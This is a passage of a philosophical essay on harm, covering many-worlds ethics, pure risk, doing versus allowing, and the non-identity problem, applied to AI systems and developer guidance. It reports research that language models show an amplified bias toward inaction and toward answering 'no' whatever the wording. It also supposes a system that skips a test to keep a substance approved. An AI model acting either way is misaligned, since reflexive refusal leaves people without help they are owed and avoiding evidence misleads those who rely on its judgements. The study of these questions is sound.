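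The same essay discusses *quantum Russian roulette*, in which a quantum device either kills you instantly or makes you rich. Playing harms you even though you will only ever experience winning, because on the branches where you die, you lose the decades you would have had there, just as someone who dies painlessly at twenty does. If branch weights count as probabilities, the game is as harmful as ordinary Russian roulette with the same odds.

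Price doubts that weighted averages are the right way to treat a group. They allow a terrible loss for one member as long as enough others gain a little, which many people reject when the members are different people in a single world. Under the heading "First, do no harm", he suggests a floor below which we shouldn't knowingly let any of our descendants fall just to bring modest advantages to the others. If he is right, the painkiller might be acceptable in a single world and wrong in many worlds, even though the doctor has the same trial data in both.

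Taken literally, such a floor would forbid everything, because every act is followed by some branch on which something dreadful happens. Tappenden (2023), in *Set Theory and Many Worlds*, gives the milder example of a smartphone that turns into a replica of a salamander. He would ignore such futures because their weight, which he identifies with objective probability, is extremely low. He also grants that their real existence may not be harmless, and mentions one of Price's scenarios as a reason to pause. A floor that ignored branches below a certain weight could guide action again, but someone would have to choose the cut-off without guidance from the physics.

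Extreme caution has risks too, as Magnus Vinding points out in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*. A doctor who refused to prescribe anything that could kill a patient on some branch would leave patients in pain on nearly every branch.

If the weights do count as probabilities, many worlds gives the same averages as a single chancy world, and harm survives in the form of $H_2$, along with the odd verdict on Buster's rescuer. The averages are also sensitive to very light branches, as Kent shows. Take a bet that wins or loses a little on branches with a total weight close to 1, and add one branch with a weight of $10^{-25}$ and a utility of $-10^{30}$. That branch alone changes the average by

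$$10^{-25} \times (-10^{30}) = -100{,}000$$

Expected utility has the same weakness in a single world, where people usually deal with it by ignoring disasters that improbable. Such a disaster almost certainly won't happen in a single world. On the many-worlds view, it does happen to the people on some branch, even if nobody included them in the calculation.

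## Is putting someone at risk already a harm?

A disaster that could have happened but didn't seems to leave nobody worse off, unless every possible outcome happens on some branch. *But You Could Have Hurt Me!* (Bowen 2022) tests this with a case. While Target is asleep, her housemate, Shooter, puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at her and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. Shooter never does this again. Suppose also that Target never finds out.

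Shooter has done something terrible, but it is hard to say what Target lost. She wakes up just as she would have otherwise, so on the counterfactual comparative account the harm is zero. If she had found out, she might have been frightened, bought a lock or moved house, but those harms would have come from the discovery. Philosophers call a case like hers *pure risk*, because the danger never materialises and the victim never knows of it. According to Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), John Oberdiek accepts that his theory of why risking is wrong must work for such cases.

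### What Target might have lost

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, thinks Target did lose something. According to Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Finkelstein argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who imposes one immediately lowers their welfare. Target would prefer not to face a chance of death, and Shooter thwarts that preference whether or not Target knows about the risk.

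Bowen replies that some thwarted desires don't matter in themselves. Dan wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes skiing, so the snow does him no good. Target likewise wants to avoid the risk of being shot only because she doesn't want to be shot, and she wasn't. If somebody did want safety for its own sake, the desire-based view would imply that Shooter harms that person but not a housemate who merely wanted to stay alive. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Yan Kai Zhou defends the desire-based view anyway, while admitting that it is widely unpopular.

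According to Oberdiek, someone put at risk loses options. If you lay a trap on a path, you take away my option of walking there safely, even if I never go that way. A self-directed life needs enough acceptable options, so losing them sets back my autonomy. This explains the path case better than the bedroom case, where Target is asleep and choosing nothing. Bowen points out that a baby has no such autonomy to lose, yet playing roulette with a baby would be no better. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, adds that the explanation sounds odd even where it applies, because someone who survives an attempted murder doesn't mainly object that she lost the option of stepping safely to the left.

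Placani's own answer is that being put at risk can damage a person's dignity, meaning their interest in having others treat them as a moral equal. In her example, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, and a passing car blocks the shot. Placani thinks the mother is worse off because her daughter has made her a target. She defends this view only for cases where someone intentionally exposes another person to risk, without consent, in order to harm them. She allows that reckless risks can damage dignity too but doesn't work out which ones do. Her argument therefore doesn't settle Shooter's case, since Shooter may have only wanted to play a game.

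In Rowe's reply, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, believing it holds one live round. She has actually loaded a blank, so the gun cannot shoot him, but she still treats his life as hers to gamble with. If the insult is the same with a blank as with a bullet, any harm she does him comes from the insult and not from the risk. Placani comes close to conceding this, because she holds that a shot sets back the victim's dignity even if someone knows it will miss. Placani may therefore have identified a real harm, but one that is distinct from the risk.

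### Wronging without harming

Many who deny that risk is a harm still think Shooter wronged Target. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, Perry (2003) separates core interests, such as life, health and dignity, from interests that derive from them. I have a core interest in not being injured, and therefore a derived interest in your not trying to injure me. Perry argues that setting back a derived interest isn't a harm, but that it can violate a right, because protecting the derived interest usually helps protect the core one. Rowe and Bowen also hold that putting someone at risk can be wrong without being harmful.

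Placani objects that Perry guarantees his conclusion by assuming at the outset that the risk sets back no core interest. But Perry makes that assumption to isolate the risk, and he accepts that putting someone at risk can subject them to indignity. Their real disagreement is over whether an insult that nobody notices is a harm.

Bowen has a further argument against counting risk as harm, based on what happens when the danger does materialise. Suppose someone exposes one victim to a 0.5 chance of an electric shock and another to a 0.25 chance of the same shock, and both victims receive it. Let the shock be a harm of 100, and let a risk be a harm in proportion to its probability. The totals are then

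$$100 + 50 = 150 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 100 + 25 = 125$$

Yet the two seem to have suffered equally. Finkelstein proposes that the harm of the outcome absorbs the harm of the risk, so each total is 100. Placani agrees, and compares the risk to a seed that becomes part of the plant.

Bowen answers that absorption makes the shocks unequal. The shock raises the first victim's harm from 50 to 100, an increase of 50, and the second's from 25 to 100, an increase of 75. But this difference depends on the baseline, since both lose 100 compared with never having been at risk. Bowen's other objection is harder to answer. Nobody has given a good reason why a loss that was real while the danger lasted should disappear when the danger turns into something worse.

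Denying that risk is a harm also creates a problem. Bowen notes that many theories allow the state to restrict people only to prevent harm, and measure a right's importance by the harm of violating it. Those theories would need another explanation of why the police may stop Shooter. Before she pulls the trigger, they can appeal to expected harm, since there is a one-in-six chance that Target will die. An AI system that tried to keep expected harm low would refuse to play. After the click, expected harm no longer explains why Shooter owes Target anything.

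### One in six, or zero

How large was the risk to Target? The answer depends on the kind of probability. The *objective chance* of a shot is a physical fact that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The probability on the *agent's evidence* depends on what Shooter has reason to believe. The probability on the *best available evidence* depends on what someone in her position could have found out, for example with a scanner that shows where the bullet is. Just before Shooter pulls the trigger, these come apart:

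| Kind of probability | Target's risk |
|---|---|
| Shooter's evidence | 1/6 |
| Best available evidence, with no scanner | 1/6 |
| Best available evidence, with a scanner in the room | 0 |
| Objective chance, once the cylinder has stopped | 0 |

The last figure ignores freak quantum events. Had the bullet been in line with the barrel, both zeros would have been ones.

Rowe notes that philosophers in this debate usually understand objective risk as *relative frequency*, the share of similar cases in which the harm happens. Target's game of Russian roulette belongs to the group of all such games, one in six of which ends in a shot, and also to the group of games in which the bullet is two chambers from the barrel, none of which does. The frequency is therefore one in six or zero, depending on the group used. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues that regulators have no good moral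 reason to rely on frequency-based risk, although the US Supreme Court encouraged them to in a 1980 case about benzene. He also thinks imposing such a risk should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if torts and crimes require harm.

Rowe's objection to objective risk uses a lottery machine that spins twenty balls and fires a gun at Adam if it draws number 13. If the risk harms Adam, the harm must begin while the balls are tumbling, because there is no risk before Beth switches the machine on and the matter is settled once a ball comes out. But suppose a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes, can tell that number 13 will not come out. Someone who looked after Adam's interests and knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk. Rowe concludes that the risk was doing Adam no harm.

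Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that objective probability is the best judgement anyone could possibly make. Like temperature, it depends on facts outside anyone's mind, and it can make someone unsafe without their knowledge. His example is a woman who lives her whole life with a heart condition that severe stress would have made fatal. If a perfect predictor is possible and foresees that number 13 will stay in the machine, then Adam's risk was zero all along, so the case doesn't show that a real risk is harmless.

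This saves the view, but it also implies that if the world is deterministic and perfect prediction is possible, nobody ever faces a pure risk, because every danger that comes to nothing had a probability of zero. The view could then be correct without risk alone ever harming anyone.

### What better predictions do to risk

Suppose Shooter plays once with each of 600 sleepers and spins the cylinder every time. On her evidence, each faces a risk of 1/6. If a risk of death is a harm in proportion to its probability, the 600 risks together are as bad as 100 deaths. Now give her a scanner and suppose the shares come out exactly as expected. For 500 sleepers the risk falls to zero, and for the other 100 it rises to one. The average hasn't moved:

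$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 1 = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

So knowledge alone concentrates the risk on those who will die if Shooter goes ahead, without making the sleepers safer on average. The harm of being at risk has disappeared for the 500, while absorption leaves the 100 with only the harm of being killed. As a system's predictions approach certainty, it will find fewer people harmed by risk alone. If the laws of physics involve chance, some risk will remain however good the predictions are.

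A wrong that depends on the evidence at the time doesn't shrink like this. Even if police scan the gun the next morning and find that the bullet was nowhere near the barrel, Shooter still pulled the trigger believing there was a one-in-six chance of killing her housemate. A system that reviewed old decisions with a better model could revise its estimates of the danger without changing its verdicts on who acted wrongly.

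Better evidence changes what an agent may do next. A robot that has scanned the revolver and knows the chamber is empty can pull the trigger to test the mechanism without taking Shooter's gamble. But if it had a scanner and didn't use it, it can't defend itself by saying that the risk was low on the evidence it had. Judging agents only by the evidence they have would reward them for not looking, which is a good reason to judge them by the best evidence available to them.

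### Ten deaths, named or spread

The incentive not to look becomes serious when the risks are small and the people are many. Take the painkiller with a one-in-a-million risk of death, and give it to ten million people. The expected number of deaths is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.000001 = 10$$

Two cases to compare with this are a policy certain to kill ten particular people and a power station with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all ten million at once.

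| Policy | Highest risk to any one person | Expected deaths | What will almost certainly happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain death for ten people | 1 | 10 | Ten people die |
| Separate risks to ten million | 0.000001 | 10 | Some people die, probably around ten |
| One shared risk to ten million | 0.000001 | 10 | Nobody dies |

If the deaths from the painkiller are independent of one another, the probability that nobody dies is about $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000.

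Before the outcome is known, each person offered the painkiller can complain of at most a one-in-a-million risk, which most people accept for smaller benefits than pain relief. The ten people in the first row have a far stronger complaint. Afterwards, the painkiller and the first policy have probably killed about the same number of people, and those who died have lost just as much in either case. The power station looks like the painkiller beforehand, but afterwards it has almost certainly harmed nobody.

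Counting risk as harm doesn't settle which moment to use, and it can give a strange total. Suppose a death counts as 1, a risk counts as its probability, and the risk to someone who dies is absorbed into the death. Certain death for ten people is a harm of 10. If the painkiller kills ten, the harm is 10 for the deaths plus almost exactly 10 for the risks to the survivors. Spreading the danger would make the policy about twice as harmful, but most people think spreading it makes the policy easier to justify.

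A better model can also turn the second row into the first. Suppose the painkiller kills only people with a rare allergy, and a new test reveals who they are. The drug's effects haven't changed, but the model now predicts certain death for ten people. If they can take something else, the test saves their lives. But suppose the substance is in the water supply and they can't avoid it. A system that ignored any individual risk below one in 100,000 would approve the substance before the test and reject it afterwards. If its goal were to get the substance approved, it would have a reason not to run the test. A system that counted expected deaths would make the same decision both times.

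### An alert nobody sent

American courts have had to decide whether putting someone at risk is already a harm. Scheuerman, in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, described them as hopelessly divided over lawsuits based on risk alone, and argued that risk by itself doesn't set back anyone's interests. In 2021 the US Supreme Court answered the question for federal courts in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had put alerts in the files of 8,185 people, wrongly suggesting that they might be on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm from the alerts. It compared the other files to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

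The other 6,332 argued that they had been at risk of TransUnion sending out their reports too. The Court replied that a risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent it, but cannot by itself justify damages. It gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, and said she would normally have no reason to sue. The Court also noted that the 6,332 had not shown that their reports were likely to be sent out, or even that most of them knew about the alerts.

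Data leaks have tested this rule, because a thief may wait years before using the stolen data. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a federal appeals court let a former employee sue after hackers posted her data on the dark web. She faced a substantial risk of identity theft, but she had also suffered distress and spent time and money protecting herself. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), another appeals court treated the exposure of a woman's name and Social Security number as a concrete injury in itself, similar to making private facts public. Both courts found a present harm alongside the risk. Target, who slept through the game and never heard of it, suffered no distress and spent nothing.

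Adar and Perry (a different Perry) propose in *Negligence Without Harm* (2023) to abolish the harm requirement in negligence law and make it unlawful in itself to create a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. People could then sue without having been harmed. A court could hold Shooter liable for what she did on the evidence she had, without deciding whether Target lost anything.

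## Does the difference between doing and allowing harm survive full causal knowledge?

Shooter pulled the trigger herself. If she had only watched a stranger play the same game with Target, most people would blame her less. They think *doing* harm is worse than *allowing* it, even when the harm is equally great and equally easy to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains why it matters whether they are right. If there is no moral difference, then a doctor who may let a patient die may also give a lethal injection, and a government may bomb civilians whenever that lowers the total number of deaths. We would also have to be outraged at our failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles.

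The distinction also limits what "avoid harm" can demand of an AI system. As a system's model of the world improves, the system will find more harms that it could prevent, and its failure to prevent each one passes the but-for test. Unless something separates doing from allowing, an instruction to avoid harm would require the system to prevent every harm it can.

James Rachels's 1975 argument implies that full causal knowledge leaves no morally important difference between doing and allowing harm. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Frances Kamm replies that the two are not equivalent. She thinks that if killing the culprit would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible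 to kill Smith but not Jones. Warren Quinn thinks the distinction concerns how much it takes to *justify* an act. The police need less justification to enter your home than a neighbour does, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified break-in by the neighbour. Killing could likewise be harder to justify than letting die, even though Smith and Jones, who have no justification, behave equally badly.

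### Dependence without allowing

A structural causal model does not mark the difference. Let $D$ be 1 if the boy dies, $K$ be 1 if Smith holds him under, and $R$ be 1 if Jones lifts him out:

$$D = K \qquad\qquad D = 1 - R$$

The second equation looks different only because of how we defined the variable. If $N = 1 - R$ stands for Jones leaving the boy in the water, then $D = N$, and the two equations have the same form.

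Philosophers have looked for a better counterfactual test of whether an agent does harm or merely allows it. One test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. This wrongly implies that a king who refuses to feed his starving younger brother kills him rather than lets him die, because without the king the brother would have inherited the throne and lived. Another test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had been absent. Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample is Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time, so the test wrongly implies that Franz merely allowed the death. A third test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Shelly Kagan points out that this erases the distinction, because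 anyone who watches a swimmer drown when they could have saved him would count as doing harm.

Besides dependence, a full physical model would show force passing from Smith's hands to the boy and none passing from Jones's. But Jonathan Schaffer's work on causation suggests that doing harm doesn't require an unbroken physical process from agent to victim. In many guns, pulling the trigger essentially removes a barrier that was keeping the gun from firing. If doing harm required an unbroken process, many gunmen would only be allowing their victims to die.

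### What each analysis needs to know

Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, argues that we need to know what the distinction between doing and allowing harm is before we can work out whether it matters morally. Philippa Foot locates it in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. You do harm if you start that sequence or keep it going when it would have stopped, and you allow harm if you remove a barrier that would have stopped it or fail to stop it yourself. We can use a good causal model to work out whether a sequence would have stopped, but not where it began. The agent's movements had causes too, and those causes had others, so Foot's account works only if we treat an agent's decision as a beginning.

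Jonathan Bennett's account relies more heavily on the causal facts. It counts your conduct as *positively* relevant to a result if most of the ways you could have behaved would not have led to it, and *negatively* relevant otherwise. Suppose 60 of the traffic system's 100 possible timing plans would bring on the child's asthma attack. If the system picks one of the 60, it allows the attack, because most plans would have had the same result. If it had known of 40 more plans that spare her, only 60 of 140 would lead to an attack, and picking the same plan would count as doing harm. The number of known alternatives explains the change, but it is a strange thing for the verdict to depend on, since the chosen plan affects her lungs the same way in both cases.

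Bennett's count also misclassifies some obvious killings. In another of Howard-Snyder's cases, an assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while a second assassin waits to shoot him if Sassan hesitates. Most of what Sassan could have done would have ended in Victor's death, so by Bennett's count he merely allowed it. Bennett doesn't think the distinction matters morally. He thinks killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid.

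Quinn distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by whether your most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act. The action can be that of an object serving your purposes. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to save some drowning people, and see someone tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run so that you arrive in time. Quinn says you kill that person. On his view, if you had left the train running for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have let the person die. The train moves the same way in both cases, so a model could distinguish them only if it included your plans.

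Fiona Woollard makes the distinction depend partly on ownership. She argues that you do harm if an unbroken sequence of *substantial* facts leads from your behaviour to the victim. The absence of a barrier is not normally substantial, but it can be if the barrier belonged to the victim. For example, someone who kicks away a rock that would have stopped a runaway car does harm if the rock was the victim's, but only allows the resulting death if the rock was their own. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of her book, objects that her use of "normal presuppositions" seems to leave her unable to account for some clear cases of doing harm.

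Quinn and Woollard both defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm because they think it protects people's claim to their own bodies. Quinn argues that if other people could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. Howard-Snyder replies that this doesn't show why rights against interference should take priority, since one could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body. Woollard tries to fill that gap by arguing that your body and belongings are really yours only if other people may not intrude on them and you don't have to keep them available for everyone else's needs.

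### Who may unplug the ventilator?

Suppose a doctor has connected a patient to the hospital's only ventilator, and the patient will die without it. Five more patients arrive who could survive by taking turns on it, so the doctor unplugs the first patient to save them. Many philosophers think she only allows him to die, whether or not she should. But if the patient's enemy slipped into the ward and pulled the same plug with the same movement, that would look like killing.

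| Account | The doctor | The enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn and Bennett | Doing | Doing |
| Rickless, following Foot | Allowing | Allowing |
| McMahan | Allowing | Doing |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabling | Enabling |

Jeff McMahan's account correctly implies that a doctor who unplugs a patient's ventilator allows harm, while an enemy who unplugs it does harm. On this account, removing a barrier to harm counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided the barrier, and only if it needs more from the agent or is not yet working. The doctor provided the ventilator, which needs continuing power and care, but the enemy did not. A colleague on the next shift who unplugged it would also be allowing harm, because McMahan lets people act on one another's behalf. But if the patient had brought his own ventilator from home, the doctor would be doing harm by unplugging it. Woollard's account gives the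 same verdict.

Samuel Rickless thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgment of the case. In a similar case, someone moves a safety net from under one falling person to catch five others. Rickless argues that even a passer-by who does this merely allows the one to die. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put all such cases in a third category, *enabling*. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it.

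Better physiology wouldn't settle whether a doctor who unplugs a patient's ventilator kills the patient or allows him to die. The patient's oxygen would fall in the same way if an enemy pulled the plug. The two cases differ in who supplied the machine, who owns it and whose job it is to run it. A microphysical description omits these facts, but it also omits debts, and an agent that stopped recognising debts after learning particle physics would have made a mistake. The distinction between doing and allowing harm can survive full causal knowledge if the agent's model also keeps track of people, their plans and their property.

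It is less clear that the distinction between doing and allowing harm can survive disagreement about who is entitled to what. Two systems that agree on the whole history of the ventilator may still disagree about whether the doctor killed the patient if they disagree about whether being connected to a machine gives a patient a claim to it.

The better an AI system can remember its past decisions and trace their effects, the more often it will find that it can still prevent harm it set in motion. Hanna discusses a case in which someone puts poison in a teapot in the morning and can still warn the man who drinks from it every afternoon. If she keeps quiet, she doesn't poison him again, but she lets her earlier act kill him. Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could save five drowning strangers instead, so failing to prevent the poisoning is worse than merely allowing harm. But if an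 unconscious man is blocking the only road to the teapot, she may not drive over him, even if five people are about to drink. So failing to prevent the poisoning is not as bad as doing harm either.

### Do people say "killed" because they disapprove?

If the distinction depends partly on claims and duties, people may be using their moral views to decide what counts as doing. In two experiments, Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008, *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*) found that people are more likely to describe behaviour as doing rather than allowing when it is morally bad. Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020) reported that normative features determine how people classify decisions at the end of life. Respondents saw the doctor as the cause of death if he had ignored the patient's wishes, and the illness as the cause if he had followed them.

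There is also evidence that causal judgments influence moral ones. Cushman and Young (2011) argued that people judge harmful actions more harshly than omissions mainly because they see actions as causing the harm. If both findings are right, people's judgments about whether an act did the harm and whether it was wrong partly shape each other. A system that learned to use "did" and "wrong" from those judgments could not treat "did" as independent evidence for "wrong".

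Other evidence suggests that people's moral judgments don't rest on how they classify an act. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that an agent's intentions affected whether people judged an act wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland present evidence that people treat enabling harm as a separate category from doing and allowing it. If so, any test that offers only those two answers would be misleading.

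The distinction may also matter less to people when they compare options. In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, Bartels (2008) asked participants about policies that either damaged a resource to prevent greater damage or let the greater damage happen. When participants evaluated the two choices together, their approval depended on the total harm, not on whether the harm was done or allowed. Anthropic's crowdworkers also chose between two options, so the format may have weakened any intuitions they had about the distinction, though Bartels's policies are very different from chatbot replies. Cushman told Brown University (2011) that the people who distinguish actions from omissions show the least evidence of careful deliberation, but added that his research doesn't show which judgment is right.

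### What developers tell their models

Some of the moral reasons for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it may not apply to machines. Kamm observes that a machine, like a person, can violate a victim's moral status, so reasons based on the victim still apply. Reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not apply if the machine has no experiences. Woollard defends the permission to allow harm on the ground that it protects the agent's body and belongings. A traffic system has neither, although its owners have both. She thinks that how the distinction applies to designers and users will depend partly on conventions that don't exist yet.

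Anthropic announced the current form of its guidance for Claude in January 2026, in *Claude's new constitution*. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, generally treats direct harms as worse than *facilitated* harms, which happen through the free actions of someone else. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. It also treats harm that Claude does on its own initiative as worse than harm it does on instructions.

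Under its constitution, Claude weighs both its counterfactual impact and whether it is the proximate cause of a harm, and better predictions would affect the two differently. If Claude learns that a user could easily get the same dangerous information elsewhere, its estimate of its counterfactual impact shrinks. Once many similar AI systems are available, another could nearly always take Claude's place, so counterfactual impact alone would excuse almost anything. Whether Claude is the proximate cause doesn't depend on whether another system would have done the same.

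The constitution's absolute prohibitions rely on the distinction more heavily. They forbid Claude to assist a bioweapons attack but don't require it to prevent one. Claude should not undermine human oversight even if doing so would stop someone else's attack. Askell and Carlsmith call some of these implications unattractive but accept them for the sake of predictability. They also give a practical reason that doesn't depend on the moral debate, which is that Claude can always obey every prohibition at once by refusing, whereas duties to prevent different disasters could conflict. This works well for a chatbot, but for a system already running a city's lights, someone still has to decide what counts as refusing. The constitution also says that, outside the absolute prohibitions, an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

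OpenAI's guidance also concentrates on what its models do. The *Model Spec* (2025) included the goal of preventing OpenAI's models from causing serious harm. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes harm minimisation one of five central values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version philosophically similar to the old one. Firm boundaries can stay fixed as models improve, but better prediction makes more consequences foreseeable. If declining to warn someone counts as an action, a model would also have to take account of the foreseeable consequences of not warning them.

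### Models that prefer to do nothing

Language models have shown a stronger preference for inaction than people have. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to make or advise on moral decisions and compared their answers with people's. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, according to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. When breaking a moral rule would produce a better outcome, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the participants. The models showed this *omission bias* again in a second study, with 474 participants, and in a third, with 491, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The human participants did not show the bias in the everyday dilemmas, according to PsyPost's *New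 research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

The models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so these results may not describe the systems of late 2026. The likely source of the bias is still relevant, though. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that the bias probably comes from fine-tuning.

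Anyone who thinks killing is harder to justify than letting die will sometimes recommend doing nothing when acting would save more people, so a preference for inaction is not necessarily a mistake. But most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, which no view about doing and allowing can justify. Suppose a woman asks whether she should have her father's ventilator switched off, and on another day asks whether she should leave it on. A model with this bias could answer "no" both times, even though her father's condition and her choices are the same.

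## Can an action harm people who would not have existed without it?

Whoever does harm or allows it, the victim has usually been someone who would have existed either way. Parfit (1984) drew attention to cases where this is not so. In *Reasons and Persons*, he describes a 14-year-old girl who chooses to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start that affects him all his life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Most people think she should have waited, and the natural explanation is that having him so early was bad for him. But the counterfactual comparative account implies that it wasn't:

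1. An act harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it.
2. If the girl had waited, this boy would never have existed.
3. His life is worth living, so never existing would not have been better for him.
4. Having him early therefore did not harm him.
5. The child she might have had later does not exist, so she has not harmed that child either.
6. If her decision left nobody else worse off, it harmed no one.

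Parfit calls this the *non-identity problem*, and it also arises for whole societies. Suppose a community can either conserve certain resources or use them up. Depletion would make life slightly better for three centuries and then much worse for many more. The choice would affect whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit thinks that after three centuries, nobody living in the community under one policy would have been born under the other. The people who have a low quality of life after depletion would not have existed without it, so the same reasoning implies that depletion harmed none of them.

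The conclusion is even harder to accept if the policy kills people. In another of Parfit's cases, a community buries nuclear waste, and many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation. Thousands of people get a disease that kills them at about 40, but none of them would have existed under a safer energy policy. Parfit thinks the policy clearly had a bad effect, although it was worse for nobody.

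### Thirty seconds of red light

Step 2 depends on how easily a person might never have existed. Parfit claims only that a person would in fact never have existed if they had not been conceived within a month of when they were. The real margin is probably much smaller. MacAskill and Mogensen note in *The paralysis argument* (2019) that a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg.

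Suppose the traffic system makes a red light on an avenue thirty seconds longer. A driver gets home half a minute later than he would have, and that night he and his partner conceive a daughter instead of the son they would otherwise have had. The daughter grows up, delays other drivers, and marries a man who would have married someone else. Her children would not have existed under the old timings. If the woman he would have married has children with another man, they would not have existed either.

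MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action has probably altered a conception once it has affected a total of 700,000 days of people's lives. If 20,000 drivers use the avenue each day, the new timings reach that total in 35 days. The estimate looks cautious. It assumes that people have one child each on average, which is about one child per 29,000 days over an eighty-year life. Far fewer than 700,000 affected days should therefore be enough.

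The share of people who owe their existence to a change then grows over generations. Parfit's figure of three centuries is for a policy that affects a whole community from the start. For a single everyday action, MacAskill and Mogensen expect hundreds or thousands of years to pass before everyone it affects also owes their existence to it. Until then, the red light can still harm some people in the ordinary way, including the child with asthma, who was already alive when the timings changed.

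Work schedules and entertainment, like traffic, change who is born by changing when people conceive. During the British miners' strike of 1974, television closed down an hour early, which Parfit says affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. An AI system that schedules hospital shifts would have the same effect. A system that matches couples would change who is born more directly, by changing who the parents are.

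### Harm without a better alternative

Elizabeth Harman rejects step 1. In *Can we harm and benefit in creating* (2004), she argues that non-identity cases do involve harm, and that the harm explains why the acts are wrong. On her non-comparative view, causing a child pain, disease or disability harms him even if he could not have existed without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a supporting example from Shiffrin. If someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head, it harms you, even if you end up better off overall.

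One problem with this view is that every life includes some pain, so having any child seems to harm the child. Some philosophers count people as harmed only if their lives fall below a normal level of well-being, but then they have to say what level is normal.

Johansson (2018), in *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases*, raises a different objection, using a case adapted from David Boonin. Wilma can conceive right away and have Will, whose incurable disease will leave his life barely worth living, or she can first take a pill every day for two months and have a different child, Liam, who will be healthy and much happier. She finds the pill inconvenient and conceives right away. Suppose Will's disease causes him no pain and only limits how much he can enjoy life. Wilma's choice still seems wrong, but Johansson doubts that the joys Will misses can count against her, because nothing she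 could have done would have given them to him.

Gardner, in *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences*, also defends reasons based on harm, using a distinction between causal and non-causal consequences. Her account of harm compares how Will fares with how he would have fared if he had *existed* without the disease. He would have been healthier, so the disease is a harm, and Wilma caused it.

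In Johansson's counterexample to this account, a surgeon gives a blind man normal sight. Her assistant always does some extra work on the patient's eyes, which sometimes improves the patient's sight further but this time makes no difference. If the man had existed but not had normal sight, the most likely reason would be that the extra work had given him better than normal sight. The account therefore implies that the surgeon harmed him by giving him normal sight.

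### Looking for another victim

Caspar Hare proposes that Wilma made things worse for "her child", whoever that turned out to be. Will has a worse life than Liam would have had, and each fits the description. Parfit had already considered this kind of answer. He compares it to saying that a general always makes his the winning side, when the general does this by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. The statement is true but doesn't show military skill. Likewise, Wilma can make things worse for "her child" without making them worse for any particular child, so Hare still has to explain why making things worse in this sense matters.

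Johansson describes a stranger proposal that does identify a particular victim. Some philosophers hold that merely possible people exist, though not as flesh and blood. If they are right, Liam exists in this sense, and there may also be a compound of Will and Liam, whom Johansson calls William. Because Will's brain is part of William, William has Will's thoughts, feelings and level of well-being. If Wilma had waited, Liam would have been the flesh-and-blood part, and William would have had Liam's much better life. Wilma therefore left William worse off than he would have been, as the comparative account of harm requires.

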